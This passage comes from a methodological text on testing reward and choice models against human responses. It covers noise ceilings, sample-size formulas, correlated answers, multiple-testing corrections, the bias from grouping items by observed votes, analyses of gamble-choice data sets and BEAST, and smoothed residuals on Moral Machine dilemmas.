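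Inoshita then estimated the lowest achievable error on GoEmotions, a collection of texts labeled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each. With seven broad emotion labels, the estimate was 26% using raw label frequencies and 39% using the small-sample method. A public classifier also had an error of 39%, so it appeared to be at the ceiling under the small-sample method but well short of it under raw frequencies.

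Across estimators and ways of treating careless labels, the estimated share of the classifier's error that is irreducible ranged from 0.38 to 1.03. The true share cannot exceed 1, because no model can beat the best achievable error, so Inoshita treats a higher value as a warning about the estimate, not as evidence of superhuman performance. To avoid using the same answers twice, Inoshita also split each text's annotators into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one and scoring the classifier on the other. The only conclusion that held in every variation was that at least about a third of the classifier's error is irreducible.

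Squared error avoids most of this problem. Its noise term, $p(1-p)$, is a polynomial in $p$, so an exact correction exists. Entropy is not a polynomial in $p$, so no estimate of it from a fixed number of answers is unbiased for every $p$. With few repeats, the corrected squared error is therefore a safer measure of the remaining misfit than the distance from an entropy-based ceiling.

### How many answers the test needs

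The number of repeats needed to detect a gap of size $d$ on one item is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,q(1-q)}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For a gap of 0.10 near $q=0.5$, the formula gives 196 repeats. Halving the gap to 0.05 raises the number to about 785.

This is stricter than requiring a precise estimate. The formula Yang and colleagues use gives about 96 answers as enough for a 95% margin of error of 0.10. But with that many answers, a true gap of 0.10 would produce a significant result only about half the time.

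Few studies can afford 196 answers to every item. Combining items makes smaller gaps detectable, provided the errors point in the same direction. For a stratum,

$$Z=\frac{\sum_i n_i(f_i-q_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i n_i q_i(1-q_i)}}$$

Suppose the model predicts 0.9 for 40 similar items, the true frequency on each is 0.82, and each has 15 answers. The expected $z$ on a single item is about −1, which is unremarkable. Over all 40 items, $Z$ is about −6.5.

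The direction matters because positive and negative residuals cancel in this sum. The Pearson statistic for the stratum avoids this by squaring each residual before summing, but it can be much less sensitive to a small, consistent error. If $q$ were 0.5 and $p$ were 0.42 on all 40 items, $Z$ would be about −3.9 and would detect the error about 97% of the time, while the Pearson statistic would detect it less than half the time.

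The stratum test depends on the total number of answers and does not strictly require repeats. One answer to each of the 50 length pairs would give a $Z$ of about −9. A researcher needs repeats to test a particular item or to see whether the items within a stratum differ from each other. If the budget is fixed and the suspected error affects a whole class of items, it makes sense to collect a few answers to each of many items. Some studies with few repeats replace $f$ with a flexible model's prediction, which gives a smoothed residual.

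### When the same people answer many items

These formulas assume that the answers are independent, but they usually aren't, because most studies ask each participant about many items. Someone with an unusually strong preference for long answers will tend to choose the longer one on every length pair. If the sample happens to include several such people, choice rates across the whole stratum shift toward the longer answer.

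If each person gives $k$ answers in the stratum, and the residuals of two answers from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+(k-1)\rho$$

With 20 answers per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The 600 answers in the example above then count as about 308 independent ones, and $Z$ shrinks from −6.5 to −4.7, which is still strong evidence. If three people had given 200 answers each, the factor would be nearly 11, and $Z$ would be about −2.

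The same problem can arise on a single item. Suppose 20 answers come from four people who each answer five times and never change their minds. The study then has only four independent answers, and at $p=0.5$ the standard error of $f$ is 0.25 instead of 0.11. The problem does not arise when 20 independently sampled people each answer once, however much they disagree.

Noise ceilings for brain recordings depend on a similar distinction. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* finds that one common estimator, which treats all variation between trials as noise, underestimates the ceiling when the trials come from people who respond differently to the same stimulus.

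A practical remedy is to bootstrap over people. The researcher draws participants at random with replacement, keeps all of each person's answers together, recalculates the stratum's average residual, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results then reflects the correlation, so there is no need to estimate $\rho$. Resampling people supports conclusions about other people answering the same items. Generalizing to other items of the same kind requires resampling items, as Rajput and colleagues did with their texts, and generalizing to both new people and new items requires resampling both.

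### Choosing the groups

A researcher can fix the strata in advance, using either theory, as with pairs in which one option is better in every respect, or a known weakness of similar models, such as their handling of answer length. The resulting test is simple and easy to interpret, but it only finds errors that someone thought to look for.

The alternative is to search for features that predict the residuals. A regression of the residuals on the items' features may be enough. A decision tree can also find combinations of features, such as long answers to factual questions. Any such search will find some pattern in pure noise, so the result has to be confirmed on fresh data that the search did not use.

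Zhang, Ding and Yang (2019), in *Is a Classification Procedure Good Enough?*, turned this idea into a formal test. They fit the model to one part of the data and standardize its residuals. They then train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the residuals from the features. Grouping the cases by these predictions separates those where the model seems too high from those where it seems too low. In the other part of the data, they calculate $Z$ for each group and add up the squares. If the model is right, the sum approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per group.

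The groups are formed without the second part of the data, so the test needs no correction for the number of groupings the search considered. The features can include ones the model never received. In simulations, the test rejected misspecified models more often than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test and two other existing methods. When the model lacked a relevant variable, that variable was usually the best predictor of the residuals in the random forest, which gave a clue to the cause of the misfit.

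A model with the right form can still misfit if it was trained on too little data. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the test after training on 50%, 75% and 90% of the data. If the test rejects the model even at 90%, more data of the same kind would probably not fix the misfit. They warn that the remaining 10% may be too small to reveal an error, so a failure to reject is weaker evidence than a rejection.

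This check does not require retraining a finished reward model, so a researcher can divide the held-out items in half. If possible, the two halves should also have different participants. Otherwise, one participant's unusual taste could create a pattern in the first half and appear to confirm it in the second.

### Handling many tests

With 1,000 items and a 5% threshold, a correct model would fail on about 50 items by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. An item then counts as misfit only if its p-value is below 0.00005, which means a $z$ beyond about ±4.1.

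The normal approximation is not accurate enough at such strict thresholds, so an exact binomial test is better for single items. Suppose the model predicts 0.9 and 12 of 20 people choose the option. The standardized residual of −4.5 seems to meet the threshold, because the approximation puts the probability of a count this low below 1 in 100,000. But the exact binomial probability is about 1 in 2,400, which is not nearly low enough to meet it.

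With that test and 20 answers per pair, a researcher would flag only about 29 of the 50 length pairs on average, even though the model is wrong by 0.4 on each of them. Testing the length pairs together as one stratum would give a $Z$ of about −42. Smaller samples may leave item tests with no power. With four answers and $q=0.7$, the most surprising possible result is that nobody chooses the option, which has a probability of 0.008, so no such item could be flagged at a threshold of 0.00005.

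Holm's method is a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Rajput and colleagues used it for their ten main combinations of added option and data set, all of which remained significant. For listing suspicious items to inspect more closely, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is often more useful. It limits the expected share of false alarms on the list, which allows a few through but finds more real errors.

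Strata need a much milder correction than items because there are fewer of them. With ten strata, the Bonferroni correction requires a $Z$ beyond about ±2.8. The $Z$ for the 40-item stratum is well beyond that, even after the adjustment for people who answered 20 items each.

### The trap of grouping by observed votes

Checking a reward model separately on items where people agreed and items where they disagreed makes the model appear to have errors that it does not have.

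Suppose the true frequency is 0.7 on every item, the model correctly predicts 0.7, and four people rate each item. Chance alone will produce the following votes:

| Votes for the favored option | Share of items | $f$ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 24.0% | 1.00 | +0.30 |
| 3 of 4 | 41.2% | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 2 of 4 | 26.5% | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 1 of 4 | 7.6% | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| 0 of 4 | 0.8% | 0.00 | −0.70 |

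The residuals average zero over all items. But on the 24% of items with a unanimous vote for the favored option, the model looks badly underconfident because it predicted only 0.7. With 1,000 items, about 240 would be in this group, and the stratum test would give a $Z$ of about 20 even though the model is exactly right. Discarding the items with a 2–2 split has a similar but milder effect, since people chose the favored option 77% of the time on the remaining items.

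Forecasters call this the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 observations and compared an ideal forecast with one that was always 2.5 units too high. Over all observations, the ideal forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the inflated one 6.96. Among the highest 5% of observations, the inflated forecast did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. Selecting cases by their outcome can therefore favor exaggerated forecasts. Similarly, tuning a reward model only on unanimous items would make it overconfident, because the best prediction for those items is 1.

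Lerch and colleagues show that grouping by the forecast avoids the problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise recommends grouping cases by prediction and averaging the outcomes within each group. For a reward model, this means grouping by $q$, which checks calibration but misses errors that cancel within a group. Grouping by item features can find those errors and is equally safe if the features don't depend on the votes under test. A label such as "controversial" or "clear winner" brings back the bias if it comes from the same votes.

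Grouping items by rater agreement can still be useful if one set of votes forms the groups and a separate set tests the model. With four votes per item, a researcher can use two to select the items and the other two to calculate $f$. In the example above, the first two raters would both choose the favored option on 49% of items. The other two would choose it 70% of the time on those items, so the correct model would pass.

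This version can even reveal errors that no recorded feature would identify. In the earlier example of errors that cancel, $p$ is 0.9 on half the items and 0.5 on the other half, while the model predicts 0.7 for all of them. If the first two raters both chose the option, the item is more likely to have $p=0.9$. On such items the other two raters would choose the option 81% of the time, so the gap of 0.11 from the model's prediction is real. The researcher can swap the two pairs of votes and repeat the test, although the two results are not independent.

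## Experiments on choices between gambles

The possible payoffs of each option and their probabilities completely describe a choice between gambles. A researcher can therefore sort the items into strata without using anyone's answers, which avoids the bias of grouping items by observed votes. The largest experiments also have several people answer every item. Checks on these data have found a clear pattern of misfit, but part of it depends on how the researchers collected the choices.

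### The laboratory and online data

CPC15 is a data set from a 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles. It contains 150 problems and the choices of 446 participants in laboratory experiments at two Israeli universities. Each participant answered 30 problems 25 times each, in five blocks of five. On average, about 89 people answered each problem.

The choices13k data set has over 13,000 problems. Its 14,711 participants were American workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant answered each of 20 problems ten times, in two blocks of five, so a typical problem has answers from only about 20 people.

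Models of these data usually predict how often people choose a gamble, averaged over everyone who saw it and the five trials in a block. One person's five answers are not independent, so the sampling noise depends on how consistent people are within a block. At a choice rate of $p=0.7$, noise adds between 0.0005 and 0.0024 to a model's squared error in the laboratory data, and between 0.002 and 0.0105 online. The lower figures assume that the five answers are independent, and the higher figures assume that each person gives the same answer all five times.

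### Relaxing the constraints on a model

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used 9,831 of the online problems to find out which assumptions of the classic theories reduced accuracy the most. They trained a series of neural networks, each with fewer constraints than the one before, and tested them on about 1,000 problems left out of training.

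The most constrained networks followed expected utility theory. They could learn any curve relating a payoff to its utility, but had to weight each utility by the payoff's stated probability. The next networks followed prospect theory and could also learn how people distort probabilities. A third kind could calculate a gamble's value from its payoffs and probabilities in any way, as long as the other gamble didn't affect it. The last kind, called context-dependent, could calculate the choice probability from both gambles in any way.

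| Model | Share of problems where the model and most participants favor the same gamble |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory with learned curves | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

Squared error fell most with the last relaxation, which let the value of one gamble depend on the other. A standard reward model cannot capture this effect because it values each option separately.

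The simplest and most flexible models differ in accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. To find out where the simple theories went wrong, Peterson and colleagues compared the predictions of expected utility theory with those of the context-dependent network, problem by problem. These differences are smoothed residuals, because the network's predictions replace the observed frequencies. They were largest when every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and when people had to choose between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble.

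The researchers then built the mixture of theories in the last row of the table. It has two utility curves, one of which gives losses extra weight, and two probability curves, one of which exaggerates small probabilities. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set the weight on each curve. When one gamble is clearly worse, the model instead predicts a fixed probability, learned from the data, that people will choose it. The mixture predicts choices on new problems about as well as the unconstrained network and needs less data.

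The ranking of the theories also depended on the amount of data. With a few hundred problems, the size of earlier experiments, cumulative prospect theory predicted better than original prospect theory. With thousands of problems, the original version was slightly better. Unlike the cumulative version, the original can value a dominated gamble more highly than the gamble that dominates it.

### Dominated gambles in the laboratory and online

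One gamble stochastically dominates another if its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower and, for some amounts, is higher. Suppose gamble A pays \$96 with probability 0.90, \$14 with probability 0.05 and \$12 with probability 0.05. Gamble B pays \$96 with probability 0.85, \$90 with probability 0.05 and \$12 with probability 0.10.

| Chance of winning at least | Gamble A | Gamble B |
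|---|---|---|
| \$12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| \$14 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| \$90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| \$96 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

A dominates B because its chance is never lower than B's and is higher in two rows. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose A, whatever their attitude to risk. One gamble dominates the other in this way in 16% of the choices13k problems.

In a 2024 re-analysis, researchers tested whether the pattern in the online data also held in the laboratory. They trained several kinds of model on one data set and tested them on the other. A network trained on CPC15 had a squared error of 0.53 on new laboratory problems (all errors from this study are multiplied by 100) and 2.77 on new online ones, so its typical error rose from about 7 to 17 percentage points. Sampling noise is greater online, but at $p=0.7$ it could account for at most about 1.05 of the 2.77. Training on the much larger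 online data set did not solve the problem either, since the resulting networks predicted the laboratory choices worse than a random forest did.

Few problems appear in both data sets, so the researchers could not just compare people's answers to the same problems. They took a network trained on each data set, had both predict all the choices13k problems, and studied the differences between the predictions. A regression on the raw payoffs and probabilities explained little of the variance in these differences, and no single payoff or probability accounted for more than 2.5%. Features that compare the two gambles did much better, with the best accounting for 42% on its own. The most useful features all measured how much better one gamble was than the other, and included the difference in expected value, the chance that one gamble would pay more than the other, and stochastic dominance. With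 these features added, the regression explained about half of the variance.

The observed choices showed the same contrast. On 95% of the dominated problems in the laboratory data, people chose the better gamble between 84% and 100% of the time. The corresponding range online was 62% to 97%. Because CPC15 is so small, the researchers first trained the laboratory network on artificial choices from BEAST, a psychological model that assumes people make fewer random errors when one gamble dominates. The observed choices show that the difference does not come only from that assumption.

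The online choices were generally closer to an even split, which suggested that they contained more noise. To test this, the researchers adjusted the laboratory network's predictions in two ways. They assumed that a share $g$ of the online participants guessed, and that the others chose like laboratory participants but less decisively. With $q$ as the laboratory network's prediction, the adjusted prediction is

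$$q'=\frac{g}{2}+\frac{1-g}{1+e^{-s\ln\left(q/(1-q)\right)}}$$

Under the logistic rule, $\ln(q/(1-q))$ is the reward difference, so $s$ shrinks every reward difference by the same factor. The best fit had 27.6% of participants guessing and $s=0.62$. With these values, a laboratory prediction of 0.95 becomes 0.76. The adjustment reduced the network's error on the online training problems from 2.69 to 1.49, closing more than half of the gap to a network trained on the online data. Although the adjustment has only two parameters, it reproduced the online network's predictions better than the regression on all the features did.

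The good fit does not show that 27.6% of the workers guessed, because the two studies also differed in population, pay and number of trials, any of which could push choices toward an even split. Nor does it make the laboratory data the correct standard. The researchers note that many laboratory participants also fail some attention checks, and that online workers scored higher on one. Still, the result changes how to interpret the misfit that Peterson and colleagues found. If many online participants guessed or paid little attention, the values in the model could be right and its account of noise would need to change. A researcher with only the online data might instead change the values, concluding that people place little value on a clearly better gamble. The fixed probability that the mixture of theories assigns to dominated gambles describes the online participants, and a laboratory sample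 would give a different number.

The re-analysis also tested whether the popular automatic method SHAP could have found the explanation. SHAP divides a prediction among a model's inputs according to how much each one contributed. Applied to the differences between the two networks, it attributed most of them to the raw payoffs and probabilities. Linear regressions on the SHAP values explained between 14% and 54% of the variance in the more useful psychological features, such as dominance. The attributions therefore contained some of the relevant information but did not single out dominance. A search for patterns in residuals therefore works better if someone who knows the subject first adds features that compare the options.

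### What BEAST does differently

BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) simulates thousands of people, each of whom adds up the difference in expected value, the average difference in a few imagined outcomes, and random noise. The imagined outcomes come from one of four mental shortcuts, such as treating all outcomes as equally likely or assuming the worst. Unlike prospect theory, BEAST doesn't distort payoffs or probabilities.

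The first version of *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a second competition, CPC18, which added 120 problems to the 150 in CPC15. The organizers kept 60 of the new problems secret until the deadline. The winning entry used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs included BEAST's predictions and separate features based on BEAST's assumptions. An entry based on BEAST without machine learning came second, and its error was not significantly larger than the winner's. The only entry that used no behavioral theory came 16th out of 20.

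After the competition, the researchers compared BEAST with older theories on 48 of the held-out problems, using only choices that people made before receiving any feedback. BEAST had a squared error of 0.0100. Cumulative prospect theory had an error of 0.0198 with random choice and 0.1406 without it. The way a theory turns values into probabilities can therefore affect its error more than the values do.

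### The puzzle of excess predictability

BEAST's error was half that of prospect theory. Yet prospect theory seemed to have almost no room for improvement on another kind of data, the values people stated for lotteries. The 2019 draft by Fudenberg and colleagues reported that it was 95% complete at predicting these values. Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, called this a paradox of excess predictability. They suspected that the newer models fit peculiarities of particular data sets and that their extra precision was an illusion.

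The two results differ partly because they measure error against different things. The lottery study scored predictions against individual valuations, so most of prospect theory's error came from disagreement between people, and even a perfect model's error would be only 3% lower. Measured against the average of the 179 valuations of each lottery, prospect theory's error would be about 2.2 and a perfect model's about 0.4, which is more than 80% lower.

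The competition data show the same effect. Plonsky and colleagues also scored each model by its equivalent number of observations, the number of people whose average choice would predict the next person as well as the model does. This number was 15.24 for BEAST and 7.24 for prospect theory. From these scores and the squared errors, we can infer that people's choice rates on the same problem had a variance of about 0.135, and that sampling noise added only about 0.001 to each model's error. We can therefore calculate how well each model would predict a single participant's choice rate.

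| Error measured against | Prospect theory | BEAST | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all participants | 0.0198 | 0.0100 | 49% |
| One participant | 0.154 | 0.144 | 6% |

The same improvement halves the reducible error but barely changes the total error, which includes irreducible noise. Completeness avoids this confusion because it excludes that noise. A model that halved prospect theory's remaining reducible error on the lotteries would raise completeness from 95% to 97.5%, which would not contradict the original finding.

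Results on stated valuations do not directly limit predictions of average choices, so Sifar and Srivastava measured the consistency of choices themselves. They gave 58 people 60 problems over three weeks and repeated half of each person's problems a week or two later. The share of people choosing the riskier option correlated at 0.85 between the two sessions, and the average squared difference was 0.0116. Several published models had smaller errors than this on their own data. Sifar and Srivastava argued that a model should not be able to predict people better than people's own earlier answers do.

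A model's error can be lower than the squared difference between sessions, because both sessions contain sampling noise. Each repeated problem had answers from about 29 people. With choice rates like those in the study, two independent groups of 29 would have an average squared difference of about 0.015 even if the true frequencies were identical. The same people answered both times and were partly consistent, so we would expect a somewhat smaller difference. The observed 0.0116 is therefore no evidence that the true frequencies changed. A model that predicted those frequencies exactly would have an error of about 0.008 against either session, and a larger group would reduce this error.

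Sifar and Srivastava also tested the models directly. When they fitted the regression model that had won an earlier competition to each person's first answer to every problem, its error was 0.004. When they fitted it to one session and tested it on the other, its error was 0.011. Some of this increase may come from fitting the noise in one session, but the first error was based on all 58 people per problem and the second on only about 29. Having half as many people doubles the sampling noise, which would account for roughly half of the increase.

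Overfitting to a known test set cannot explain the results of CPC18, since the entrants had not seen the test problems. But Sifar and Srivastava use "overfitting" more broadly, to describe models that do well only under the conditions in which researchers collected the data. The large errors that models make when transferred between CPC15 and choices13k support that concern.

The choice of problems may also contribute to the puzzle. Sifar and Srivastava fitted 16 theories to older data and found that even the oldest, which favors the higher expected value, predicted participants' choices about as well as most later ones. But every problem offered a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two outcomes, usually of similar expected value. Only one of the 60 problems contained a dominated option, so the test can hardly show whether a theory handles dominance. In that problem, participants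 could lose 0.30 for certain or take a gamble with a 96% chance of losing 0.30 and a 4% chance of losing 2.10. They chose the gamble about 21% of the time.

Fudenberg and colleagues likewise used lotteries with only two outcomes, and they warned against generalizing from them. The use of two outcomes cannot be the whole explanation, because Liang lists lotteries with three outcomes among the cases where economic models are nearly complete. The benchmark in that study was a regression algorithm, which may have missed some of the predictable variation.

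Prospect theory's flexibility could also explain the good fit. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) raised this possibility after finding that a three-parameter version was 95% complete on 25 of the lotteries. However, *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) found that a two-parameter version was almost as complete as the full model even though it ruled out many more patterns, so flexibility alone is unlikely to be the explanation.

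Most of the apparent contradiction disappears when both errors are measured against the same target. But BEAST and prospect theory still differ in how well they predict average choices on problems more varied than the original lotteries.

### Newer models of gambles and games

In the final version of the competition study, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) call the winning combination BEAST-GB. On two large data sets, it predicted choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data and better than dozens of behavioral models. It also transferred well to experimental contexts it had not seen, even compared with using people's choices in one context to predict choices in another. The gains from adding BEAST to machine learning were therefore not limited to small data sets, although Peterson and colleagues had found that BEAST alone fell behind their best network as the amount of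 data grew.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, found that changing the noise in a model can matter as much as changing its values. They had 4,900 people play 2,416 two-player games. In each game, each player chose one of two moves, and the two choices together determined both payoffs. Each person played 20 games without feedback, which gave about 39 decisions per game.

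The researchers measured completeness relative to a neural network, with random guessing as the baseline. Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the other's, was only 22% complete. A behavioral model reached 82%. This model assumed that players dislike risk, expect their opponent to move at random, and follow the logistic rule when choosing their own moves.

That model multiplied the difference in expected utility by the same factor in every game. Zhu and colleagues then let a network set this factor separately for each game, along with a second factor for how noisy players believe their opponents to be. With players reasoning one step further about their opponents, this version was 96% complete. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well raised completeness only to 97%.

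To see what the network had learned, the researchers looked for features of a game that predicted the noise factor and combined them into an index of complexity. In games with a high index, people's choices responded less to differences in expected utility. People also took longer over these games, and in a follow-up experiment they reported less certainty about their choices. The correlations were modest, between 0.21 and 0.24, but they are useful because the index was built without response times or reported uncertainty.

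This is a second reason why people's choices can be closer to an even split than a reward model predicts. In the online gambles, the likely cause was the participants, and here it was the difficulty of the items. In both cases, the model could correctly predict which option people tend to prefer but give probabilities that are too extreme. Scaling down the reward differences for the affected group would correct this without changing the order of the rewards.

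### Critical tests

Before large data sets were available, psychologists often tested theories with a few carefully chosen items. In a critical test, the theory makes a prediction that no choice of parameters can change. If people clearly do the opposite, the theory is wrong, however well it fits other items.

Gambles A and B above come from tests of this kind by Michael Birnbaum. Both modify a simpler gamble that pays \$96 with probability 0.90 and \$12 with probability 0.10. A improves it by replacing half of the \$12 chance with \$14, while B worsens it by replacing a small part of the \$96 chance with \$90. But A lists two poor outcomes and one good one, while B lists two good outcomes and one poor one. Birnbaum found that about 70% of undergraduates chose B.

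Cumulative prospect theory always values A at least as highly as B, so with the logistic rule its prediction for A can't fall below 0.5. Suppose 100 people answer and 30 choose A. Even at $q=0.5$, the most favorable prediction the theory allows, the standardized residual is −4. The dominated problems in choices13k do not refute the theory in this way, because most people chose the better gamble on nearly all of them and a noisier choice rule could make the predictions fit. A critical test needs a problem where most people choose the gamble the theory values less, because extra guessing can move a predicted frequency toward 0.5 but not past it.

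Birnbaum also showed people the same gambles with some outcomes split so that they could compare them line by line. The 90% chance of \$96 in A, for example, became an 85% chance and a separate 5% chance of \$96. Most people then chose A. The payoffs and total probabilities were the same in both versions, so a model that receives only those numbers must make the same prediction for both. To fit both results, a model needs information about how the experiment presented the gambles.

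*From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024), by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, describes a way to search for critical tests automatically. An algorithm looks for small sets of choices on which a trained neural network predicts behavior that a theory cannot explain, even when the theory's parameters are adjusted to fit. Applied to expected utility theory, the procedure found both known anomalies and new ones. People in a paid experiment then violated the theory on the new items about as often as on the classic ones. The experiment was necessary because a network trained on data from people who guess or misunderstand the task could produce anomalies that other people would not show.

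Researchers who compare models by overall prediction reasonably object to relying on critical tests. A theorist can usually repair a theory after one failure by adding a mechanism for that kind of item, but the repair may not improve its predictions for other items. Peterson and colleagues tested 21 other well-known theories of risky choice on the online problems, and none predicted better than prospect theory. Several of them allowed one gamble to affect the value of the other, as the best network did, so having the right kind of mechanism was evidently not enough to outperform prospect theory.

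The prediction competitions combine the two approaches. Their problems include demonstrations of 14 classic anomalies, such as the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, and many ordinary problems from the same range of payoffs and probabilities. A model has to predict all of them with one set of parameters, which makes it harder to succeed with a separate fix for each anomaly. But the final score is an average, so a model can win while failing on one of the 14. Reporting the residuals for each anomaly next to the overall score would reveal such a failure.

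## Moral dilemmas online: judging residuals against a second model

Peterson and colleagues compared expected utility theory's predictions on gambles with those of a neural network to find where the theory failed. The method comes from a slightly earlier study of moral dilemmas. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) fitted a simple reward model to about 15 million online decisions, used a network to locate its errors, and added features to correct them. The name "scientific regret minimization" reflects the idea that a researcher should regret only the errors that a better model could have avoided.

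### The decisions and the models

The decisions come from Moral Machine, a website that asks people what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. The car can stay in its lane and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group is drawn from 20 kinds of character, including men, girls, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. The site collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. Agrawal and colleagues used the 15,226,477 decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. In some of these dilemmas one group was crossing legally and the other illegally, and in others there was no crossing signal.

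Their starting model, called Hybrid, gives each side a value:

$$v=\sum_k u_k c_k-\lambda_1 s-\lambda_2 t$$

Here $c_k$ is the number of characters of kind $k$ on that side and $u_k$ is the utility of saving one of them. The variable $s$ is 1 if the car has to swerve to save that side, and $t$ is 1 if the people or animals on it are crossing illegally. The logistic rule then gives the choice probability. The model has 22 parameters, one for each kind of character and one for each penalty.

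The reference model was a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters that received the same information about each dilemma as Hybrid. The researchers trained both models on about 80% of the distinct dilemmas and tested them on the rest. Hybrid predicted 75.6% of the test decisions correctly, and the network predicted 76.8%.

If we use a coin flip as the baseline and the network as a proxy for the ceiling, Hybrid's completeness is 96% for accuracy and about 86% for log loss. The lower figure for log loss suggests that some of Hybrid's probabilities are wrong.

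Agrawal and colleagues also report an upper bound of 80.4%, but they calculated it in-sample, by testing a lookup table of majority answers on the same decisions they had used to build it. This makes the bound too high, because the table is always right about a dilemma that only one person answered. If people in general are evenly split on a dilemma and three of them answer it, the table matches 75% of those answers on average. Many dilemmas had few answers because the site could generate millions of different dilemmas. The true ceiling is therefore probably between 76.8% and 80.4%.

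### The error behind a good score

On one dilemma that 2,541 people answered, 30% chose to kill the human. Hybrid predicted 70%, and the network predicted 27%.

The car was heading for a human who was crossing illegally, and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. Both penalties applied to the human's side, one for the illegal crossing and one because the car had to swerve to save the human. Together they outweighed the difference in utility between the human and the animal, so Hybrid's value for the animal's side was 0.84 higher. Under the logistic rule, people's choices imply that the human's side was worth 0.84 more.

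The five largest differences between Hybrid and the network were all on dilemmas of this kind. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier conference paper, gives examples from a similar model fitted to 12.5 million decisions. In each row below, the car is heading for the character in the first column.

| In the car's path | In the other lane | People who saved the first character | Simple model | Network |
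|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman, crossing illegally | Cat, crossing legally | 78% | 41% | 80% |
| Baby in a stroller, crossing illegally | Cat, crossing legally | 83% | 43% | 80% |
| Old woman, crossing illegally | Cat, crossing legally | 67% | 31% | 62% |
| Man, no signal | Boy, no signal | 11% | 42% | 10% |

The last row shows a second type of error. When the two sides differed mainly in age, people favored the younger side much more strongly than the simple model predicted.

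Such errors barely affect the overall score because the dilemmas are uncommon. The supplement to *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes how the site generated its dilemmas. Under those rules, about one pedestrian dilemma in 39 has humans crossing illegally in the car's path and animals in the other lane. Predicting 70% instead of 30% on all of these dilemmas would lower overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

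### Why the largest raw residuals mislead

One way to look for errors is to sort the items by the size of the raw residual, $f-q$, and inspect those at the top. Agrawal and colleagues argue that in a large data set the biggest raw residuals mostly reflect noise.

If its two parts, lack of fit and sampling noise, are unrelated, the correlation between the raw residual and the lack of fit is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{fit}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{fit}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}}$$

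where the two $\sigma$s are the standard deviations of the lack of fit and the noise across items. Suppose the lack of fit has a standard deviation of 0.05 and each item has 20 answers. Near $p=0.5$ the noise has a standard deviation of 0.11, so the correlation is only 0.41.

The top of the list is even less reliable than this correlation suggests. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for each of 100,000 items with 20 answers each, and the true frequency is 0.5 for 99% of the items and 0.6 for the rest. About 43 items will have a raw residual of at least 0.4 in either direction, and the model is right on about 40 of them. Adding more items of the same kind increases the largest chance deviations but not the size of the model's real errors.

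### Smoothed residuals

Agrawal and colleagues therefore used smoothed residuals. If $\hat p$ is the network's prediction, the smoothed residual is

$$\hat p-q=(p-q)+(\hat p-p)$$

The network's error, $\hat p-p$, replaces sampling noise. It can be smaller than that noise because the network learns from the answers to many similar dilemmas, not just the one in question.

According to Agrawal and colleagues, smoothed residuals track the lack of fit better than raw ones when

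$$\text{average of }\left[2(p-q)(\hat p-p)+(\hat p-p)^2\right]<\text{average sampling variance}$$

The sampling variance of an item with independent answers is $p(1-p)/n$. If the network's errors are unrelated to the simple model's, the first term averages to zero, and the condition holds when the network's average squared error is smaller than the sampling variance. In a simulation with a known curve and noisy observations, smoothed residuals became more accurate than raw ones at about that threshold.

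With 20 answers per item and $p$ near 0.5, a network with a typical error below 0.11 would meet this condition. On the dilemma with 2,541 answers, the standard error of $f$ is 0.009, so the network would have to be accurate to within one percentage point. Smoothing therefore helps most on items with few answers.

A researcher can't check the condition directly, because it involves $p$. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that it held once the network predicted better than the simple model, which took more than 100,000 decisions in the conference paper. But the condition compares the network's error with the noise, not with the simple model's error.

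### The dilemma with 99.4% agreement

The largest raw residual in the Moral Machine data came from a dilemma in which the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans. Hybrid had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%.

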